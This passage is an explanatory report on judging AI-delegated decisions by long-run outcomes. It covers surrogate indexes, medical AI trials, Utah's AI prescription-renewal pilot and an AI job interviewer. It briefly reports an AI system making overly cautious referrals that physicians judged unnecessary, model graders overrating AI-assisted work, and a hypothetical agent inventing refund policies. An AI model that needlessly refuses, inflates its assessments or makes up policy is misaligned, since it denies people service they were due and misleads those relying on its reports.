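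Comparability means that customers in the experiment stay at the same rate as past customers with the same early measures and background. Athey and colleagues point out that earlier research on surrogates relied on this assumption without stating it. It would fail if repeat contacts used to require twenty minutes on hold and now require only a short typed message. Customers might then mind them much less. If the true weight is now −0.10 instead of −0.30, the same experimental results imply that retention rises by 1 point.

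The two datasets alone can't test these assumptions, because the past records don't show who had the agent and the experiment has no data yet on who stayed. Testing them properly requires an experiment with follow-up long enough to observe the delayed outcome.

### A test on nine years of employment records

Athey and colleagues had such an experiment. In the late 1980s, researchers ran randomised trials of GAIN, a Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside county, 4,405 people were in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group. Over the 36 quarters (nine years) of records, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

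The researchers then pretended to have only Riverside's early results. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The table compares the index with a simpler method, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
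|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index almost exactly matched the true long-run effect, while the average effect so far was nearly twice as large. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, which raised employment quickly, but the gain then faded. The index accounted for some fading because it was fitted to data from the other counties, where having a job early on only weakly predicted employment years later.

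In the first row, which uses one quarter of data, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points with a standard error of only 0.3. A researcher with only that data would have been confident in an estimate less than a fifth of the true size. Six quarters turned out to be enough, but the researchers could see that only because they had the full nine years.

They also calculated what the six-quarter data could show without each assumption. Without surrogacy, the effect could lie anywhere between a fall of 18.6 points and a rise of 12.4. Without comparability, it could lie between a fall of 7.6 and a rise of 19.4. Most of the precision therefore comes from the assumptions. Comparability did not quite hold, since long-run employment was about 1 point lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early records. This difference had little effect on the estimate here.

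### Decisions at Netflix and a newspaper

A company often needs to know only whether to go ahead with a change, which is easier than estimating the size of its effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied such decisions at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. An A/B test is a randomised experiment that compares versions of a product. The 200 tests covered 1,098 new versions, which changed the algorithms that personalise the service for each member. For each version, the researchers used the first 14 days of data on a measure to predict its average over 63 days. They then checked whether the prediction led to the same decision as the full 63 days of data.

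The decisions agreed about 95% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach because most changes to an established product make little difference and the usual decision is to leave it alone. When the 63-day data supported a launch, the index agreed in 65% of cases. When the index supported a launch, the 63-day data agreed in 79%. Together, these figures imply that at most about one version in ten deserved a launch. If 100 versions in 1,000 did, a manager who never launched anything would be right 90% of the time. Using the index would identify 65 of the 100 good versions, miss 35 and add about 17 that the longer data did not support.

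The mistakes were fairly harmless, as the index never favored a version that was significantly worse in the 63-day data. Zhang and colleagues also argue that Netflix can tolerate missing some good ideas. Two-week tests could free enough capacity for up to four times as many experiments, and running about 53% more would make up for the missed launches. This assumes that further ideas would be as good as the existing ones and that extra tests add little burden. Those assumptions may hold for a streaming service, but hardly for a hospital that wants to know whether one discharge agent is safe.

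Netflix's test was also rather easy to pass. The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so the index already covered 22% of the period it was predicting. Many of the outcomes that people care about also take longer than two months to appear.

In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) followed newspaper subscribers for 18 months to find a rule for deciding who should get a discount. This is closer to what a delegated agent does, because the rule makes a separate decision about each person. In August 2018, the Boston Globe cut the price for 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. It chose them at random, with a higher chance for people who seemed likely to cancel. The researchers based one rule on an index built from six months of payments and reading habits, and later based a second rule on actual 18-month revenue.

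The rule based on the index earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than the rule based on actual revenue, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more, so the loss from not waiting could be nothing or substantial. With at least two months of data, the index rule detectably beat giving nobody a discount, while rules based only on revenue from the first one to six months did not. One month was too short for the index because the discount lasted eight weeks and no subscriber had yet seen the price go back up.

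Choosing an action requires less accuracy than estimating its effect, which also helped the newspaper. If a discount would bring in $30 from a subscriber and the estimate from the index is $10, the newspaper still makes the right choice. An error costs money only when it changes the sign of the estimated effect, which happens most easily for subscribers whose true effect is close to zero. Yang and colleagues estimate a total gain of $4–5 million over three years from their approach, but they projected this figure from the index, so it isn't independent evidence that the index works.

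### When past records mislead

Past records can give the wrong weights even when a company has millions of them. Pandora, an internet radio service, learned how large the errors can be by running an unusually long experiment. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising and kept each assignment the same for 21 months. On average, the group with the fewest advertisements heard 2.7 an hour, and the group with the most heard 5.0.

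Listeners reacted slowly. A 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02% after the first month and by 0.07% by the end of the experiment. The effect levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A one-month experiment would have shown the right sign but only about a third of the true effect, and a company that relied on it might have played far too many advertisements.

Pandora's ordinary records also contain variation in advertising, because advertisers target some cities and age groups more than others. Goli and colleagues tried several standard methods of estimating the long-run effect from this variation instead of from the experiment, and the answers were often badly biased. The experiment showed that more advertising led more people to pay for the version without it, while the methods that did not use randomisation implied that it led fewer people to pay. People who hear more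 advertisements also differ in other ways. City dwellers, for instance, might hear more of them and listen less for unrelated reasons. A surrogate index, which Goli and colleagues did not test, takes its weights from the same sort of records and can go wrong for the same reason.

An index went wrong in this way for Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. A randomised trial found that the programme raised fourth-year earnings by $15.30 a week. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) split the trial's participants at random into two halves, so that the halves were comparable by design. They then hid the fourth-year results in one half and who had been assigned to the programme in the other. A standard index based on work and earnings in the second and third years gave an estimated effect of $7.05 a week, less than half the trial's figure.

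Hung and Chen think the likely cause is ability, which the records do not measure. Able people tend to earn more both early and late, so low early earnings in past records are mostly a sign of low ability. People in training also earn less for a while, but only because they are in class. The index cannot distinguish them from people with low ability, so it treats their temporary loss as a bad sign.

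Their remedy uses two rough indicators of the hidden factor, in this case whether someone had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language. The method puts the certificate into the prediction formula as a stand-in for ability and uses language to correct for the error in that stand-in. The estimate rose to $16.43, close to the trial's result, but its standard error rose from $3.70 to $7.92, so the 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32. The correction also requires that English as a first language have no effect of its own on later earnings once ability, early earnings and background are taken into account, and employers may well pay fluent speakers more.

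Noise in the early measures causes a different problem. Clicks, ratings and visits are rough indicators of things a company cannot observe directly, such as satisfaction. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, work out how much this matters. If k measures each consist of satisfaction plus their own independent noise, an index built from them captures only the fraction

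k·σ_S² / (k·σ_S² + σ_E²)

of the true effect, where σ_S² is the variance of satisfaction and σ_E² the variance of the noise. When the two variances are equal, one measure captures half the effect and nine capture 90%. Large numbers of overlapping measures make ordinary regression unstable, so Lal and colleagues recommend methods such as ridge regression, which keeps the weights small. In their simulations, these methods did much better than picking out the measures that correlated best with the outcome.

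Noise only makes an effect look too small when there is one hidden factor, but it can reverse the sign when there are two. Suppose a new agent raises satisfaction, which adds 3 points to retention, but lowers trust, which takes away 4. The company has nine measures of satisfaction and one of trust, all equally noisy. By the same formula, the index captures 90% of the gain and half of the loss, so it shows an effect of 2.7 − 2.0 = +0.7 points when the true effect is −1. Adding a tenth measure of satisfaction would make the error slightly larger, while adding a few more questions about trust would make it much smaller.

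### How often effects change direction

Technology companies never publish most of their long experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a one-day workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities compared their experience. Their typical problem was to use seven days of data to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users six months later.

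Most participants did not think that effects commonly change sign. Researchers at Microsoft had looked for an experiment with a significant effect in one direction and later a significant effect in the other, and found none. Changes in size are more common. A badge feature at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but later by only 2.5%.

Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest predictor, the early value of the long-run measure itself, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. They were sceptical of elaborate indexes, partly because managers lose trust in an index if nobody can explain why it has moved. But they mostly judged predictors by whether they led to the right decision. The first month of Pandora's experiment would do well by that standard, even though it showed only a third of the long-run effect.

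The known reversals are mostly about quality, and Sigerson and colleagues collect several:

- Facebook stopped sending notifications that were unlikely to be relevant. People at first spent less time on Facebook, but after a year they were spending more than the control group.
- Facebook also turned off some of the quality terms in its ranking formula for a random group of users. The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and "adsfarm" content. After one month these users were more active on most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active.
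- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a holdout group.
- Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately showed some users less relevant results. They put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Participants named two other situations where reversals are more likely. Games that push players hard to spend money can raise revenue at first and then lose those players. Pricing experiments on travel sites can mislead because some people book further ahead than others, and Airbnb has found that this can give the short-run and long-run effects opposite signs.

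In the quality cases, people used a worse product more at first because it caught their attention or made them work harder, and it took them months to change their habits. A surrogate index would probably not have helped much. In past records, people who click and scroll a lot are usually loyal users, so the index would have given clicks a positive weight. A 63-day comparison like Netflix's might also have ended too early to detect the reversals at Facebook.

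It is hard to know how rare reversals are. Participants thought that published accounts exaggerate how common they are because reversals make better stories, which seems plausible. But companies run few long experiments, and they tend to stop a test early when a change looks clearly bad. When a change looks good, they often give it to everyone, which leaves no holdout group to reveal later harm. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

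An analyst can take the weights from past experiments instead of ordinary records, much as medical researchers use many past trials to validate a surrogate. Participants preferred this where possible, but it requires at least as many long experiments as the index has measures, and few companies have that many.

Chance can also create a false link between early and late effects. If one arm happens to get users who are slightly more active, both its early and its late results will look good, even if the change did nothing. Analysts can remove this error by randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. The true effect is the same in both halves, but a chance imbalance in one doesn't carry over to the other.

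### From product changes to new agents

Almost all the evidence from platforms concerns modest changes to products people already use regularly. Some work on AI agents is similar. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies face much the same problem when they adjust a chatbot's language model or standing instructions. A company that has run twenty experiments on its support agent's instructions can probably learn something useful from them about the twenty-first.

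Replacing support staff with an agent is a much bigger step. Participants warned that simple early measures can perform badly when a company launches a new product or radically changes an old one. They generally agreed that an index works only for experiments of the same kind, so one learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking. A notification index can also go out of date as the notifications change. One participant thought broader measures could carry over from one kind of experiment to another. The two views are compatible if what matters is whether the changes work through the same mechanism. An agent that answers faster than staff may affect customers through waiting times, which the company has years of data on. If the agent also invents refund policies, the company may have no comparable data.

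An index can also stop working because people start trying to raise it. One participant described a team that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends everybody a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity goes up, but it no longer indicates that people like the product.

The outcomes also differ. The simplest predictor does well on platforms because listening in the first week is an early version of listening a year later, but many outcomes of delegated work have no early version. A loan that will default in its second year usually looks like any other in its first week, and so does a benefit decision that will later fail on appeal. Participants mentioned a similar problem with travel bookings, which are too rare to observe in a short test, so analysts have to look for other signs of what people intend. For loans and benefit decisions, an index would have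 to rely entirely on such indirect signs, and its weights would come from cases that people decided.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, though even one or a few can show whether an index works. These experiments have to be large. The support company would need about 73,000 customers in each arm for a year to measure a 1-point change in retention to within half a point either way, and few organisations have that many customers. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a public library of indexes that have matched long-run results in several studies, so that smaller organisations could use one that others have already tested.

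## Following patients after AI-assisted decisions

Medicine has some of the best evidence on what happens after an AI-assisted decision, because clinics can phone their patients and screening programmes can check who later develops cancer. Many studies assess only the decision itself, but a few also report how patients were doing two weeks to two years later.

Two of the studies concern AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health uses in its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As the officer fills in the patient's electronic record, a language model checks each part and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the officer can choose to open, and red shows a warning the officer must read before continuing but can ignore. Both studies used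 OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a current model might do better.

### Fewer errors in the records

The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared clinicians who had an AI tool with colleagues who did not, across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians checked the records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and all those who answered a survey said the tool improved their care. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

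Judging from the study's figures, the physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half. Yet when Penda phoned patients afterwards, 4.3% of those seen without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those seen with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Many common illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does, and most of the errors that a physician can find in a record evidently don't stop the patient from feeling better soon afterwards.

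The researchers also had language models rate the visits, and these ratings favoured the tool more than the physicians' ratings did. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the physicians found 13% fewer. An organisation that saves money by having one model grade another's work may therefore overestimate the quality of that work.

### Treatment failures within two weeks

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial with planned follow-up. It enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The researchers randomised officers instead of patients because an officer could use what they learned from the tool when treating patients without it.

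Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which officers had the tool. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Two physicians from an independent panel, who also didn't know which officers had the tool, judged each reported event.

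The panel physicians also reviewed 2,000 records and again rated those made with the tool higher. The odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater for the diagnosis, the completeness of the note and the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. In the raw counts, the odds were about 8% higher with the tool. In the trial's main analysis, which adjusts for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (an odds ratio of 0.77).

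The most likely reason for the change of direction is that the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. The largest clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the tool group and only 9% of the other group. Another clinic, Pipeline, saw 2% of the tool group and 13% of the other group. If treatments fail more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients at those clinics can have more failures even if the tool helps. The example that follows shows this with invented figures for two clinics.

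| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at a clinic with sicker patients | 72 of 2,400 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Failures at a clinic with healthier patients | 16 of 1,600 (1.0%) | 40 of 3,000 (1.3%) |
| Failures at both clinics | 88 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The tool reduces the odds of failure by about a quarter at each clinic, but the combined totals make it look slightly harmful. Randomisation usually prevents such imbalances, but the study randomised only 103 officers across 16 clinics, and they saw very different numbers of patients.

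The adjusted figure is the better guide because it mainly compares officers who work at the same clinic, but it is still uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may cut the odds of failure by almost half, do nothing or raise them by 8%. Agweyu and colleagues put the effect at 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, but these are not independent confirmations because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

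### How many patients a trial needs

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Few tools halve the number of treatment failures, and a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would still be well worth having for about four cents a patient, the average cost of running the model. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, the number of patients needed in each arm is approximately

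n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance that the trial will detect the effect if it is real. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025 ≈ 10,800

The same formula gives about 2,300 patients for a fall from 2% to 1%, so detecting an effect half as large requires almost five times as many.

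Randomising officers further raises the number of patients needed. Patients treated by the same officer tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients of 90 different officers. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5. The same factor raises the requirement from 10,800 to 16,200 patients per arm, or 32,400 in total, about three and a half times as many as they analysed. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still. Only 31 patients in the trial died or were admitted to hospital, 14 with the tool and 17 without. Simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on these outcomes. The team and its partners decided not to extend the trial.

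A hospital that tests an agent acting alone might need fewer patients. If the agent carries no memory from one patient to the next, the hospital could randomise patients individually, and 10,800 per arm might be enough.

### Why 14 days is early for chronic disease

Two weeks is a reasonable time to wait for much of what Penda treats, since 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection. But high blood pressure often causes no symptoms until it contributes to a stroke or heart attack years later. If an officer misses it, the patient will probably feel fine on day 14, and the visit may well count as a success in the trial. Diabetes can also do damage for years before a patient notices.

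The researchers therefore looked separately at how officers handled these conditions. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults and started treatment for 17% of those they diagnosed, compared with 5.5% and 24% for officers without it. Chance could explain both differences, but neither is evidence that the tool helped. Officers with the tool also classed fewer people as at risk of diabetes (50% compared with 54%). Agweyu and colleagues think the tool may have identified some people as already having diabetes who would otherwise have been classed as at risk, which would be an improvement.

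Following the same patients for longer would add little useful evidence. Only 59 people in the trial started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, far too few to detect an effect on strokes even after ten years. A larger trial could measure blood pressure after six or twelve months. Blood pressure has a much longer record as a surrogate outcome in drug research than a physician's rating of a note.

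### Reviewers who read the notes and doctors who saw the patients

The Penda trial may have been too small and too short to show that better records lead to healthier patients. The records may also have improved more than the care did. Officers with the tool could copy its suggestions into the patient's notes, and a fuller note will probably impress a reviewer even if the patient gets the same treatment.

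*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, compared reviewers who read the notes with doctors who had met the patients. Health workers examined 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined each patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Later, the physician rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. An early software error always put the original plan first, so the researchers used only ratings made after they corrected it.

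Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after receiving the model's feedback, and said after 95% of visits that it had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had seen the patients found little improvement. They judged that 64% of the original plans contained an error, and the feedback lowered this share by 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6. Slightly fewer plans left out a needed medicine, but slightly more included a useless test.

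Three academic physicians, who saw only the written notes and test results, reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients. The share of plans in which they found an error fell by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the physicians at the clinics recorded a fall of 4 points, which could be due to chance. The sample is small and not typical, because the researchers picked cases where the clinic's physician had seen serious potential harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans. Even so, an evaluator who had only the academic reviews would have thought far better of the tool.

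To check the plans without relying on anyone's opinion, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. After feedback, the health workers' plans included 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urinary infection tests, and one of each would have been positive. The plans dropped 30 unnecessary malaria tests and one that would have detected the disease. Across the three conditions, the feedback did not significantly reduce the share of plans with the wrong treatment.

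Much of the disagreement between the two groups of physicians seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's feedback led health workers to plan more treatment for these patients, and the academic reviewers gave more credit for this than the clinic physicians did. The reviewers may have understood the long-term risk better, or the clinic physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that the extra treatment would work. Only years of follow-up could show who was right, and the study could not provide it because nobody treated a patient on the basis of the model's feedback.

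### From cancers found to cancers missed

Breast screening has a delayed outcome that researchers can observe within a few years. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers.

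The early results were good. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that radiologists using AI had less reading to do and raised no more false alarms than those working without it. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Together with the number of cancers missed, these percentages imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

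Finding more cancers doesn't always benefit patients, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the woman, and detecting them exposes her to treatment she didn't need. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. A screening method that misses dangerous tumours will result in more interval cancers.

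The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The trial does not establish the "12% reduction" reported in headlines, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, or from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, a gap of 11. If AI had no effect, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13 between groups of this size.

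MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers, so the whole confidence interval had to lie below 1.20. Its upper end was 1.18, so AI met this criterion. To show a reduction, the whole interval would have had to lie below 1.00. A non-inferiority test makes sense here because AI saves radiologists' time, and a health service may reasonably adopt it if patients do no worse. But the 20% limit, about 0.35 additional interval cancers per 1,000 women, is a judgement about how much harm would be acceptable, and someone who valued the saved time less might have chosen a stricter limit.

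The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were already large or advanced (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers present them only as descriptive findings.

The rise in the share of cancers caught, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically significant, but finding harmless cancers can inflate it. The share is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so each additional slow-growing tumour found raises it. If these estimates are accurate, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women and there were 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so only about one in seven of the additional cancers would have come to light before the next round. Radiologists might have caught the others at a later screening, in time or too late, and some might never have caused harm. Results from the next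 round would help show whether AI is finding dangerous cancers earlier, because if it is, there should be fewer left to find.

### When the clinician no longer decides

Clinicians made the final decisions in all of these studies. Clinicians at Penda could ignore the tool, a physician treated every patient in Kano, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram in Sweden. The Swedish software came closest to making a delegated decision, because it selected which mammograms needed a second reader.

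It is hard to infer from such studies how an agent would do alone, because clinicians can block good advice as well as bad. The Penda trial's panel examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%, and the panel thought their response was justified in 28%. An agent with authority to act might have done more good there, but nobody would have stopped it from following the 4% or so of warnings that were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. In Kano, by contrast, 53% of the model's recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those that health workers chose to follow, so the workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good ones.

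Follow-up data on systems that act alone are scarce. The closest case so far is a pilot that Utah began in January 2026 with a company called Doctronic. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part legally in decisions about renewing prescriptions. From a list of about 190 medicines, patients choose one that a clinician has already prescribed for them, answer some questions and pay $4. The system can renew a medicine for up to 90 days but cannot start a new one or handle controlled drugs.

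According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians review the first 250 renewal requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI system then handles requests alone unless its rules require it to involve a clinician. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order, though the company expected to switch to fully automatic renewals soon. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board had asked the state to halt the programme.

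Almost all the results so far measure agreement with physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The company publicly cites the 97% figure, but counting second opinions this way can only raise the approval rate, because they covered only renewals the first physician had not approved.

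The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a clinician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would improve its agreement with reviewers, but a cautious referral may lead some patients to get an overdue blood test.

A more basic problem is that the AI may lack information it needs. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require regular blood tests. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* comment summarised by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can access test results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. Measuring how often reviewing physicians agreed with the AI would not reveal this fault, because they judged each renewal by the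 information the AI had gathered. The academic reviewers in Kano were similarly limited, having never met the patients. The State of Utah has since listed better access to health records among its improvements to the pilot, in slides for the licensing board titled *Healthcare AI*. It has also removed one drug from the pilot's list.

There are no figures yet on how patients fared in the months after a renewal. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It also said the office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most outcome measures to later phases. Waiting for reports is a much weaker check than phoning every patient, as the Penda researchers did. Someone whose kidneys slowly get worse on a renewed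 drug may never connect the two, and so may never report it to the state.

The numbers are also small. According to state data that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic relayed, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. The company reports no adverse events. If no one in a group of n patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 600 patients that is 1 in 200, assuming someone checked on all of them for long enough to detect harm.

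Utah is expanding its pilots of AI in health care. *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (KLIF, 2026) reports that in October the state authorised an AI system to issue initial prescriptions for acne, with doctors still reviewing every case. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) also describes a pilot in postpartum physical therapy.

Outside evaluators could learn a lot by randomly assigning eligible renewal requests to the AI or to ordinary clinics, then comparing blood tests, missed doses and hospital visits over the following year. The clinic patients would serve as the holdout group, which matters because ordinary renewal has risks too. Doctronic argues for automation because people stop taking medicines they need when a new prescription is too much trouble to get, and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for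 an appointment is also at risk. However, the American College of Physicians warns that a refill request may be an important chance to notice that a disease is getting worse.

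## Hiring and lending, where outcomes are seen only for those accepted

Employers and banks have outcomes only for the people they accepted, so it is hard to tell how good their choices were. This is known as the selective labels problem. Randomisation helps with part of it, as a very large experiment with an AI interviewer shows.

### An AI agent that interviews applicants

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a firm that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the rest choose between the two.

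The agent talks to applicants by phone and tells them at the start that it is an AI. It follows the same guide as the recruiters, which covers up to 14 topics, and chooses its follow-up questions. Applicants then take a language and reasoning test. A human recruiter reviews the recording, transcript and test scores, and decides whether to make an offer.

In a survey, 48% of the firm's recruiters expected the AI interviews to lower retention, and only 13% expected them to raise it. The actual results were better than these forecasts.

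| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 13,557 | 40,103 | |
| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.70%) | 3,904 (9.73%) | 1.12 |
| Started the job | 763 (5.63%) | 2,653 (6.62%) | 1.18 |
| Still employed after one month | 626 (4.62%) | 2,172 (5.42%) | 1.17 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain any of these three differences. Jabarian and Henkel think the agent collected more useful information. It covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for recruiters, and the recruiters who reviewed its interviews gave fewer low scores. But 7% of its interviews broke down for technical reasons, and 5% of applicants refused to go on talking to an AI.

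Speed may also have helped. In *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a podcast about a later version of the paper, the economists Benzell and Fradkin point out that an AI agent can interview people as soon as they apply, while they are still keen. According to *Hiring heroes*, a blog post by Eightfold, which sells AI interviewers, the study's remote applicants finished the interview a median of 0.32 days after showing interest if the AI conducted it and 0.51 days if a recruiter did. That difference of four or five hours seems too short to explain the whole effect, although medians don't show how long the slowest applicants waited. The firm gains whether or not speed is the reason, but a company whose recruiters already call back within the hour might gain less.

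### More hires, not longer stays

All three percentages count outcomes per applicant, so the 17% rise in retention reflects the 18% rise in applicants who started work. Among people who started, the share still employed after a month was nearly the same (1.17 / 1.18 ≈ 0.99), at 82% in both groups.

The gain can be split into three factors, for offers per applicant, starts per offer and stays per start:

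1.119 × 1.050 × 0.998 ≈ 1.173

About two-thirds of the gain comes from recruiters making more offers. The rest comes between the offer and the first day, when new hires have to pass the client company's checks and turn up for training, which a substantial share never do. None of it comes from what happens after people start work. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, states that among people who accepted an offer and started work, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days. In the paper, the 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started.

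This firm benefits a lot from more hires per applicant because its clients always need more staff. Benzell and Fradkin note that an employer with a single vacancy gains nothing from a higher offer rate. That employer would want to know whether the person it hires will be better.

The equal retention rates are only weak evidence that recruiters did not lower their standards. For every 10,000 applicants, the AI group produced 99 starters on top of about 563. If these 99 were weaker and only 70% of them stayed for a month, retention among all starters would fall from 82% to 80%. The experiment could easily have missed a drop this small, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in retention between the groups runs from 3.3 points lower to 2.9 points higher.

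The comparison among starters is also no longer randomised. Applicants were randomly assigned to interviewers, but the interviews then influenced who got a job, so the two groups of starters may be different kinds of people. Counting per applicant avoids this problem because everyone in the experiment has an outcome, and rejected applicants are counted as not working there a month later.

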